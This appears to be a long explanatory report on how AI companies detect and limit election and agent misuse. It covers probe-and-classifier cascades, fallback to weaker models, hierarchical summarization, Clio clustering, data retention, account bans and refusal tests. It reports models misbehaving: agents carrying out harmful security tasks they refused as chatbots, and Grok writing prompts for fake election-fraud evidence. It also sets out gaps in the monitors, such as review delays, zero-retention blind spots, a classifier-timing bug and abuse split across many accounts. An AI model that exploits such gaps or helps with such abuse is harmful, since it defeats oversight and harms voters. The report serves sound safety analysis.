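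This table shows how much computation each design uses relative to the older pair of classifiers, as Cunningham and colleagues reported for their weapons safeguards.

| Design | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 |
| Probe, followed by probe and classifier together | 3.5 |

Only part of these savings came from the cascade. A newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software accounted for a threefold reduction on their own.

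Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version. The comparison slightly favors the final system because the 23.7% figure was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 takes more compute to run, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage.

Other companies divide the work differently. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. One such combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, although the error bars overlapped, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much. Google has since deployed cyber misuse probes in Gemini. OpenAI's first stage for biology, as Cunningham and colleagues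 describe it, checks only whether the conversation is about biology, and the next stage judges whether it is harmful.

A topic filter of this kind would rarely trigger the compute-heavy second stage for elections, since only about one in 200 US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app is about them. But the filter would have to recognize marlowcountyvotes.org as election-related from the name alone. It would miss a political operator registering a harmless-sounding name for a fake local newspaper.

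Cost matters more for such everyday abuses than for weapons, where a developer may accept a large expense to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each for a different harm. If each added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and these increases added up, ten classifiers would more than triple that cost. Additional probes would add very little, apart from the second-stage checks they trigger. Anthropic has confirmed using the two-stage design for at least one harm other than weapons. SC Media reported from the documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the model's cybersecurity safeguards first screen its internal activations, then have a classifier make the final decision.

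### Checking an agent while it works

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on a chatbot with preset questions, and said the results might not carry over to other uses. Alfano and colleagues tested a newer kind of probe on long agent sessions, though they were looking for cyber misuse. Their probe keeps a running summary of the session, so the score at each token also reflects earlier messages. It scores the user's requests, the model's reasoning and the commands the model sends to other software.

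The researchers set the thresholds so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. It then caught 93.1% of the harmful segments in the test sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text of each segment and what came before it, caught 72.7%. But on single cybersecurity requests with no surrounding session, all three language models the researchers tried did better than the probe when false positives had to be kept low. The bare Marlow County instruction looks more like one of these single requests.

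The probe slowed the model only slightly. Reflection AI ran its model on four graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. With 64 simultaneous users, total output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared one of these chips, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate fifth chip reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but the extra chip is expensive.

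In these tests, the user received each token only after the probe had scored it. Some systems are less strict. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for attaching probes to live models, distinguishes between inline probes, which can abort an answer, and asynchronous probes, which only observe. An operator also has to decide whether the software should let the answer continue (failing open) or stop it (failing closed) if an inline probe takes too long.

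Timing is especially important when the answer is an action. During red-teaming of the first Constitutional Classifiers, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. That is about a paragraph of chat. A command to click "Pay" is probably much shorter, so a similar delay could let an agent buy a domain after the classifier had flagged the purchase.

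### What happens after a flag

Steering is the gentlest way to intervene in a live conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that when a classifier detects a possible attempt to generate spam or malware, the company can automatically add to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation. The nudges of October 2024 may well have worked this way, though Anthropic has not confirmed it.

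In the Marlow County case, an added instruction might be for Claude to ask whether the user represents the election office and wait for an answer before paying. The contractor would lose a few seconds, the volunteer might choose a better name, and the scammer could lie. Steering also works only if the main model follows the new instruction, whereas withholding the command works regardless of what the model does.

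Anthropic says it can stop Claude from responding at all "in a narrow set of cases". Tests before the 2024 launch of computer use showed that the tool could help people produce and distribute more spam, so Anthropic also gave itself the option of disabling it for accounts with signs of misuse. Someone who lost the tool over the Marlow County request could still ask Claude questions, but would have to fill in the registrar's form by hand.

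Handing flagged requests to a weaker model became prominent with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. When classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of early sessions involved no handover. Anthropic had deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin".

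Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic initially planned to reduce, without telling the user, the quality of some answers about a third subject, the development of advanced language models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's results, and Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison quoted its promise that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did.

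On the current Fable models, Opus 5 takes over flagged requests about biology and language model development, and Opus 4.8 takes over those about cybersecurity. The user gets a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Opus has its own classifiers, which may block the request again. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, don't go to another model. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Anthropic offers the same setting for Opus 5 and 5.5.

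Businesses that build their own agents on Claude have to set up the handover themselves. Otherwise, their software receives a notice that the model has stopped, and the agent may leave a form half finished.

Handing a request to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from unusual ability. If Opus 4.8 cannot find a software flaw that Fable 5 can, sending the request to Opus reduces the risk and still gives an honest user some help. Registering marlowcountyvotes.org or writing a few hundred fake comments takes no special ability, so a weaker model could probably do either just as well. For these abuses, the developer has to steer the model, stop the action, or deal with the account.

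The cybersecurity classifier would probably not catch the Marlow County request. Anthropic's list of uses covered by Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers includes phishing that delivers malware but excludes fraud that involves no malware or other hacking. It also excludes automated purchases. Separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities, but Anthropic does not specify which. A fake election site that only asks for Social Security numbers could therefore fall outside the model's best-documented safeguard.

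The same list covers identical requests from different people. For hacking techniques that security professionals also use, Anthropic says legitimate and harmful use differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expects to block most of these techniques on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows are trustworthy, and it already has a verification program for security work on its Opus models. If county election offices and their contractors could verify themselves in a similar way, the system could identify who is making the request, which is the most important missing fact in the Marlow County case.

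### Classifiers for elections and social media

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company uses automated classifiers to detect signs of election-related violations. It does not explain how they work, what they cost or how often they are wrong. Anthropic describes the constitutional method as adaptable to any topic, so it may use something similar for elections. There are no published figures on how well the method would work for elections, and no published design for a classifier that detects deceptive social media posting by an agent.

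Some open classifiers, such as Meta's *Llama Guard 3*, have a category called "Elections". NVIDIA's model page, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, lists the same category for the next version. Microsoft's model page, *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, defines it narrowly as factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, including when, where and how to vote. A page on marlowcountyvotes.org with the wrong election date would qualify, but registering the domain would not, since a registration contains no claim about voting. Posts from a hundred invented voters praising a candidate would not qualify either if they didn't mention the voting process.

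A developer can rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions to cover cases such as election abuse. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes two other options. Qwen3Guard has a category for "Politically Sensitive Topics", and its streaming version checks text token by token. gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about whether a text violates a written policy that the developer supplies. The study used both models to look for hidden instructions in citizens' opinions, so it provides no accuracy figures for election abuse.

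The nearest published figures come from *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which tested three generations of Llama Guard on 669,280 prompts asking a model to write misinformation. The newer versions flagged more of the prompts, upwards of 30 to 50% in most cases, but still classified a large portion as safe. Many misleading requests about public health, policies or institutions did not fit any of the classifiers' categories. The prompts covered misinformation in general and contained no agents, accounts or domain names, so the results apply only to the writing stage of an influence operation.

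## How usage is monitored across conversations and accounts

Suppose a customer's program asks Claude to open a web page, click the banner at the top and close the tab. The customer might be a web designer testing the banner, or might be running a click farm, because advertisers often pay website owners for each click, even if nobody was interested in the product. A real-time classifier that scores only this exchange has little evidence to tell the two apart. If the program makes similar requests for 400 different sites, testing becomes a much less plausible explanation.

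*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a click farm to explain why Anthropic needed another kind of check for computer use. A classifier scores each exchange separately, and counting how often an account exceeds the threshold doesn't help if no single click exceeds it. Developers also train classifiers on harms they have already thought of, so the classifiers may miss others. Having staff read all the traffic that classifiers don't flag would be impractical and would intrude on many innocent people.

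### Summarizing the summaries

Anthropic's method, hierarchical summarization, has four steps:

1. A language model condenses each exchange, including the screenshots, from as much as hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The summary covers what the user seemed to want, any real-world outcome, and details such as the language used.
2. A model receives hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, discusses possible harms and cites representative exchanges.
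3. The model assigns a harm level, using written descriptions and examples of each level. Anthropic uses the levels to choose which reports people should review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

The random sample is a useful precaution. A model that had misunderstood an account would probably cite the exchanges that fit its mistake.

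Anthropic gives the model a list of harms to look for and tells it to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. For example, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

To validate the first step, members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries with the original exchanges, which came from both red-teaming and real use. They rated 96% of the summaries at least "mostly" accurate and 98% at least "mostly" complete. Sumers and colleagues do not report how many summaries the team checked. The raters also worked for the company that built the system.

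If 4% of summaries are inaccurate, about 16 of the click farm's 400 summaries would be wrong, and the other 384 would still show the pattern. But if an account registers one deceptive domain among 400 ordinary tasks, a single inaccurate summary could hide it. The method is therefore probably better at catching repetitive abuse, such as spam, than one-off acts.

There is less evidence for the user-level reports. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable indicators of usage patterns. They measured precision (the share of flagged users whom reviewers confirmed as violators) and recall (the share of violators whom the system flagged), but published neither figure. Recall would be hard to establish because it depends partly on users whom nobody had a reason to review.

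### Foreseen and unforeseen harms

When Anthropic launched computer use, it used system prompts and prompt classifiers to prevent foreseen harms, such as the creation of social media accounts, and summarization to find worrying patterns and unforeseen harms. This is consistent with the nudges of October 2024, although Sumers and colleagues give only account creation as an example and do not mention domain registration or government websites.

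The division makes sense because one screenshot is enough to recognize a sign-up page but not a click farm. It also lets Anthropic build a classifier for a new abuse if reviewers keep finding it. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using summarization to monitor cyber misuse, and it listed automated influence operations among the abuses the method could reveal.

The drawback is delay, because a pattern has to exist before anyone can summarize it, and then a person has to review the report. Sumers and colleagues do not say how long this takes. A few hours may be acceptable for advertising fraud, but a false post about polling hours on election morning has done most of its damage by evening. Anthropic therefore also uses classifiers to immediately block the misuse they can recognize, but this does not help with a new kind of abuse on the day it first appears.

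### Grouping conversations from many accounts

An operator can also spread the work across many accounts. If 200 accounts each write three posts praising a candidate, a report on any one account will seem to describe an enthusiastic voter. Monitors have to compare accounts to find the connection.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then sorts the embeddings into groups with a standard algorithm called k-means. The algorithm starts with k center points, assigns each embedding to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats. This reduces the total

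Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding for conversation i and μᵢ is the center of its group. Finally, a model writes a title and short description for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio matched 94% to the correct broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured sorting by topic, so it does not show how much abuse Clio finds. Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject, though no single conversation broke the rules. Investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can catch reworded requests that a search for identical text would miss.

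Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use conversations after the October 2024 launch. Before that year's US election, it had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, then grouped them with Clio. Staff examined the groups and investigated the suspicious ones with further runs and limited manual reading.

Clio can also reveal gaps in classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. A group with high ratings and few flags suggested the classifiers were missing something. They found this way that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

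Clio can miss a single serious case because it looks for similarities among many conversations. Clio's descriptions can also be too alarming. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which gives guidance to outside researchers, warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompt encourages the model to describe harm clearly. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will usually find something. A group labeled as coordinated political posting might therefore consist largely of volunteers writing the same leaflet. Tamkin and colleagues said in 2024 that Anthropic did not take automated action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

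### Privacy in research and in enforcement

Clio has four layers of privacy protection when Anthropic uses it for research. The model leaves private details out of its answers about each conversation, and later out of its descriptions of groups of conversations. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups.

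For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final check, and authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This is hard to avoid if the purpose is to ban someone, but it means users under investigation have much weaker protection than users in a research study. Their main protection is a limit on who may see the results. Similarly, Sumers and colleagues say that their summaries have the same access restrictions as the original conversations.

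Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies and received only the categories and the number of conversations in each. When such studies find violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team.

Even the research version may not be fully private. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted on a local copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told them it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In its appendix, the company argues that planting conversations to expose another user would be extremely difficult in practice. It also reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the pilot's data without identifying anyone.

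Annamalai and colleagues respond that the system's privacy then depends on an attack being impractical, not on a formal guarantee. They seem to be right that the Imperial College audit does not settle the matter, because the auditors examined finished data, whereas the attack interferes with how the tool produces that data. But nobody has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's live system.

### From a flag to a ban

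If a reviewer reads the report on the 400 clicks and agrees that it looks like fraud, Anthropic can take action against the account, from a warning to a ban. For customers who reach Claude through the API, which lets their own software call the model, warnings depend on the level of violations across the entire account.

Until November 12, 2026, Anthropic's policy provided for action "if we learn that you have violated" the rules. It now provides for action "if we suspect that you may have violated" them. Rijo, who compared the two versions, noted that the new one also adds warnings and limits to the list of responses. Anthropic was already issuing warnings during the 2024 elections, so adding them to the policy brings it closer to existing practice.

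The change from "learn" to "suspect" could matter more. It lets Anthropic suspend the click-farm account based on the pattern and investigate afterwards, which reduces delay. But it also lets the company suspend a real web designer who tests a lot of banners. Anthropic does not define how strong a suspicion must be, or promise that a person will review the case first. In 2025, Sumers and colleagues wrote that users faced enforcement if reviewers confirmed the violations. It is unclear whether Anthropic has changed this procedure or only given itself more legal discretion.

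A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, and the Safeguards team can then investigate. According to Anthropic, they can still delete their accounts and usually export their data, although the type of violation may restrict what they can export. A member of an organization that Anthropic has paused for "unusual activity" can request a review. The company has also warned that replies are taking longer than normal, so an appeal might be of little use to a campaign in its last week.

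The figures below for January to June 2026 come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Those for the previous six months come from an earlier Anthropic report.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

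Bans increased almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. This suggests that the additional bans included more mistakes, but the figures do not give an error rate, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans and someone who has lost a thousand automated accounts is presumably less likely to appeal than an honest user. The totals also include bans for reasons such as using Claude from an unsupported country. Very few are likely to concern elections, since Anthropic counted only about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide in 2024.

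A flag can affect privacy even without a ban. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when consumers delete a chat, the company normally removes it from storage within 30 days. If automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same periods to business products. Neither rule requires a person to have confirmed the violation, so Anthropic could keep the web designer's record for several years even though the flag came from a misunderstanding.

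### Users behind a business account

Many people use Claude through another company's product. For example, Anthropic may receive requests from all 10,000 customers of a scheduling app through the app's single account. If one of those customers is running a click farm, a report on the account would still describe mostly meetings and reminders, and might not mention the click farm.

Anthropic suggests that businesses attach an identifier to each user's requests, hashed so that it distinguishes users without revealing who they are. It also advises businesses to warn, throttle or suspend customers who repeatedly break the rules. Sending the identifiers is optional. Without them, Anthropic can still warn the developer or ban the app, but a ban punishes the app's other users for one person's conduct. The developer can often find the offender more easily, if it keeps its own records and is willing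 to check them.

### Data the developer does not keep

Some businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company does not store their prompts or the model's responses after processing them. Real-time classifiers can still run, but the company has no stored conversations to summarize later. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organizations with such agreements from Clio, including its safety runs.

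Cloud resellers also complicate monitoring. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the cloud provider processes the data on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages. Anthropic advises Bedrock customers to store prompts and responses themselves if they want to check for misuse.

With the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards, or divide an espionage campaign into small tasks. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated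 flag. A tamper-proof log records each access.

On Bedrock, customers must first choose a data retention setting. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that under this setting it retains data and shares it with the model's developer, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in AWS. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's reviewers can see.

The rule does little about everyday abuses such as fake comments, because it exempts the weaker models that can also produce them. An organization with a zero-retention agreement could use one of these models to run a network of fake accounts without leaving Anthropic a record to review. The main protection is that Anthropic must approve such agreements, so the customers are less likely to be anonymous operators.

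Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, objected to the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyze it over time. Flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November 2026.

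This arrangement works well for a bank whose employee's password has been stolen, since the bank wants to know, but not when the customer is the offender. A public relations firm that runs fake accounts would itself receive the warning about them. Anthropic designed the system with large, established companies. It gives examples of misuse including cyberattacks, biological threats and stolen credentials, but does not mention election manipulation or deceptive posting.

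OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that also looks for patterns across interactions without letting staff read them. When the system detects a risk, it tells OpenAI only the category and severity, and OpenAI can decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and may share the content with OpenAI to appeal. OpenAI therefore keeps more control over enforcement than Anthropic appears to under its new system, but its staff may have to decide without seeing the content that triggered the alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

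*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an August 2026 DeepLearning.AI article, pointed out that keeping data from a company's employees is different from keeping it from the company's software, which has to decrypt a conversation somewhere to scan it. At that time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit or explained in detail how its design would work, so a business would largely have had to take the privacy claims on trust.

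### Evidence from outside the conversation

Even complete records cover only what passes through Anthropic's servers. If someone has Claude write 200 comments and then posts them by hand or with ordinary software, the conversation will contain only the writing. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio covers conversations, not what people do with the results, and that it may miss misuse spread across several companies' models.

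Anthropic tries to fill some of these gaps with threat intelligence. Its investigators look for unusual behavior, such as a spike in an account's activity, and compare their findings with industry reports and other outside data. They also monitor social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. If researchers expose a network of fake accounts on a social media site, investigators can search for users who wrote matching posts with Claude.

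OpenAI's investigations team does similar work and publishes reports on the operations it disrupts. Tamkin and colleagues cite an early example, Ben Nimmo's May 2024 report for the company on covert influence operations. OpenAI (2025) says technical systems also help it detect misuse, so it combines automation with investigation much as Anthropic does. But both companies' investigators need records to match against the public posts. If a customer has zero retention, OpenAI's team might know about an alert and have the suspicious posts, but be unable to check whether its own model wrote them unless the customer agreed to share the conversations.

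## Controlled tests of refusal, by developers and by outsiders

Monitoring finds misuse after it has begun. To learn beforehand how a model will respond, testers send it prohibited requests and count how often it refuses. Because they wrote the requests, they know which ones the model should refuse and can calculate an error rate, which is very hard to do with real traffic. But the rate applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and real attackers may write differently.

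### Anthropic's election tests of April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from three kinds of election test. The first used 600 prompts modeled on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were requests for things the usage policy prohibits, such as election misinformation, and half were legitimate requests, such as for campaign content or civic engagement resources. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time.

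Half of the requests in this test are legitimate, so a model that refuses everything would score 50% rather than 100%.

Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) had explained the company's general approach two years earlier. The process begins with outside experts, such as Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. They start with questions an ordinary user might ask and move on to deliberate attempts to break the rules, trying each prompt several times. A language model then receives a handful of their prompts as examples and writes hundreds more in the same format.

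Generating prompts this way makes it easy to repeat a test on every new model, but some of the prompts are irrelevant. When Anthropic checked a random sample of 64 from a set of more than 700 questions about running EU elections, it judged 89% to be generally relevant. If the same share of the 300 harmful prompts from 2026 were irrelevant, about 33 of them would have tested little. The 2026 announcement doesn't say how many prompts a model wrote, or whether people or a model graded the answers.

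The second test simulated influence operations over several turns of conversation. A user might first ask what worries voters in a certain suburb, then request profiles of some typical residents, and finally ask for posts in those residents' voices to publish from separate accounts. The first two requests could come from any campaign, and only the last one reveals the deception. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Both models did clearly worse than on single prompts, and these conversations are probably closer to how an influence operation would use a chatbot.

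### How much a perfect score proves

Opus 4.7 made no mistakes on 300 harmful prompts, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, and each prompt is an independent draw, the chance of getting through all 300 without a failure is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were 0.5%, the chance of a perfect score would be about 22%, so such a score would be unremarkable. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be about 5%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but provides little information about lower rates. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this limit. To lower it to 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmful prompts with no failures.

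Sonnet 4.6's score of 99.8% corresponds to one inappropriate response in 600, assuming Anthropic ran each prompt once. The announcement doesn't specify whether Sonnet helped with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one. If it helped with a harmful request, its true failure rate on harmful prompts could be as high as about 1.6%. Either way, a one-response difference is no reason to think Opus is safer.

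Anthropic didn't publish how many simulated conversations it ran, which makes their results harder to interpret. If there were 100, a score of 94% would be consistent with a true rate from about 88% to 97%, and a score of 90% with a true rate from about 83% to 94%, so the gap between the two models could easily be due to chance.

These calculations account only for sampling error. They assume the prompts are representative, but prompts that resemble ordinary conversation are probably easier to refuse than ones from someone who has spent a week looking for a weakness. The mix of prompts is also artificial. Half were harmful, whereas Anthropic found that only about 0.002% of conversations in its 2026 sample broke its election rules.

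### Safeguards the tests left out

Bernard pointed out that Anthropic ran these tests before applying system prompts and later monitoring. Anthropic says it also ran the simulated conversations without these safeguards, which reduce the risk further once it deploys the models. The scores of 94% and 90% therefore reflect what the models learned in training, and the complete system should do better.

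It is unclear how much classifiers and monitoring add to the model's own refusals, because Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an election score for all three together. Suppose a model fails in 6% of simulated influence operations and a classifier catches 80% of those failures. If the two make mistakes independently, 1.2% of the operations get through. The share is probably higher, since a conversation that looks innocent enough to fool the model may also fool the classifier.

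Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single prompts and longer conversations. Anthropic compared its own chat website, which includes these instructions, with the API without a system prompt. Businesses that use the API write their own system prompts, so an influence operation that builds its own software can leave the safety instructions out. The April scores may be a better guide for that customer than for someone using the website.

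Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are no longer Anthropic's newest models. For Opus 5, it introduced new multi-turn election tests, on which the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Because the tests are new, the result can't be added to the April series. Newer models are not always better at refusing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. That finding covers all areas of its usage policy, not only elections.

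### Influence operations without a human operator

In the third test in April, Anthropic checked for the first time whether a model could run an influence operation by itself, from planning through many steps of execution. The company tested the models with and without safeguards. With safeguards and training in place, the latest models refused nearly every task.

Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, because testers can't tell from a refusal what a model could do if somebody got around the refusal. Sharma and colleagues used a model of this kind to write training data. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic concluded that even these two would need substantial human direction.

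*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarizes the test as Anthropic described it for Mythos Preview. The model received tools for operating accounts on a simulated social media platform. The platform had moderation and other users who pushed back, so the model had to keep the campaign going as well as write persuasive posts. One of the two scenarios was an astroturfing campaign to suppress voting.

This is the closest published test to the social media abuse that worried Anthropic in October 2024. It checks actions as well as text, and includes the obstacles a real operator would face. But a simulated platform may be easier to fool than a real one, which can also check phone numbers, internet addresses and payment details. It could also be harder to fool, for example if the simulated moderators are unusually alert.

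In July, Anthropic ran an updated version of the test on Opus 5. Without safeguards, the model remained "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation", and the fully trained model continued to refuse. The low capability seems odd because Opus 5 is stronger than Opus 4.7, which had completed more than half of the tasks in April. Most likely, the updated test is harder, or completing half of the separate tasks falls far short of running a whole campaign, or both.

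Models' limited abilities therefore still seem to offer some protection against fully automated campaigns. That protection is much weaker against a person who plans the campaign, sets up the accounts and has a model do the laborious parts. In that case, the model's refusals and the safeguards around it have to stop the abuse.

No recent public test appears to give a separate score for registering deceptive domains or misusing government websites. Anthropic does test its models for malicious computer use, and says that Opus 5 did as well as or better than Opus 4.8 across its agent safety tests.

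### Agents that carried out what chatbots refused

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced CUAHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that operate a computer. The benchmark shows why scores from chat conversations may not apply to agents. The nine models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

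The main part of the benchmark has 52 tasks, such as turning off a firewall, stealing passwords or permanently deleting a system's logs. The researchers ran each task in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model could do no real damage, and allowed the model up to 15 steps. A program then checked whether the model had completed the task, for example whether the firewall was off. The researchers gave the instructions plainly, without any jailbreak.

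Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the tasks and refused 2%. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 54%, and GPT-5 completed 42%, the lowest rate.

Tian and colleagues also tested the same models, both as chatbots and as agents, on 52 more familiar harmful requests, such as writing fake news or explaining how to make synthetic cocaine. Only the system prompt differed, and the agent's version allowed it to use a command line and the internet. Claude 4 Sonnet refused 96% of the requests as a chatbot and fulfilled 4%, but it fulfilled 21% as an agent. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fulfilled 10% as a chatbot and 44% as an agent. One plausible explanation is that developers had done most of their safety training on chat conversations, so the models were less likely to recognize a harmful request in another setting.

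The researchers then checked how much of the remaining safety came from refusals. They removed the malicious purpose from the computer tasks, kept the difficulty the same, and tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new versions. The model refused none of the harmless versions and completed 43 of them, compared with 31 of the 52 harmful tasks. Refusals therefore seem to have prevented about 12 harmful tasks, and the model's limited skill seems to have prevented another nine.

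Tian and colleagues concluded that newer models were riskier as agents, even though they did better on earlier safety tests. The evidence is weak for agents using a command line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8 percentage points more harmful tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about four tasks, and the researchers ran each task only once per model. When the models worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, as in Anthropic's original tool, the difference was 37 points, or about 19 tasks. Agents working this way often opened an unrelated program and got stuck in it, so much of the increase probably came from greater skill. Computer-use skills have improved greatly since then, and a model that still accepted such tasks would now complete far more of them.

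Monitoring the agents was also harder than monitoring chatbots. Tian and colleagues had four language models judge whether an agent's behavior was unsafe, and the models averaged only 77% accuracy. Access to the agent's written reasoning helped a little. Hierarchical summarization, the approach Anthropic uses for computer use, improved performance by up to 13%, but the researchers still considered monitoring unreliable. Accuracy can also overstate how well a monitor works in practice, because when almost all activity is harmless, a monitor that never flags anything can be more than 99% accurate.

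All seven task categories in CUAHarm concern computer security, and none involves posting on social media, buying a domain or filling in a government form. The drop in refusals might be smaller in those areas, or it might be larger, because posting a comment looks much less suspicious than deleting system logs.

### The Brennan Center's tests

Developers choose their own prompts, grade their own models and decide what to publish, so outside tests are a useful check. The Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan US law and policy institute, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. Hendrix (2026) interviewed the study's co-author Lawrence Norden about the results in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

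The researchers first posed as people who sympathized with election conspiracy theories, drawing on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They asked six chatbots about claims such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. All six rejected every claim. Norden had expected them to give in, since chatbots tend to flatter their users. Half of all responses still contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

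The second part of the study is closer to deliberate misuse. The researchers asked the chatbots how to make false election material as convincing as possible, and according to Norden, all of them helped. The researchers then asked for 100 prompts that anyone could paste into an image or video generator to produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most of the chatbots refused because they recognized the purpose. xAI's Grok wrote the prompts, and in one run it said that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. In later runs, it wrote the prompts without this remark.

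With these prompts, the researchers got at least some deceptive material from every image, video and audio tool they tried. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives examples from the study, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters.

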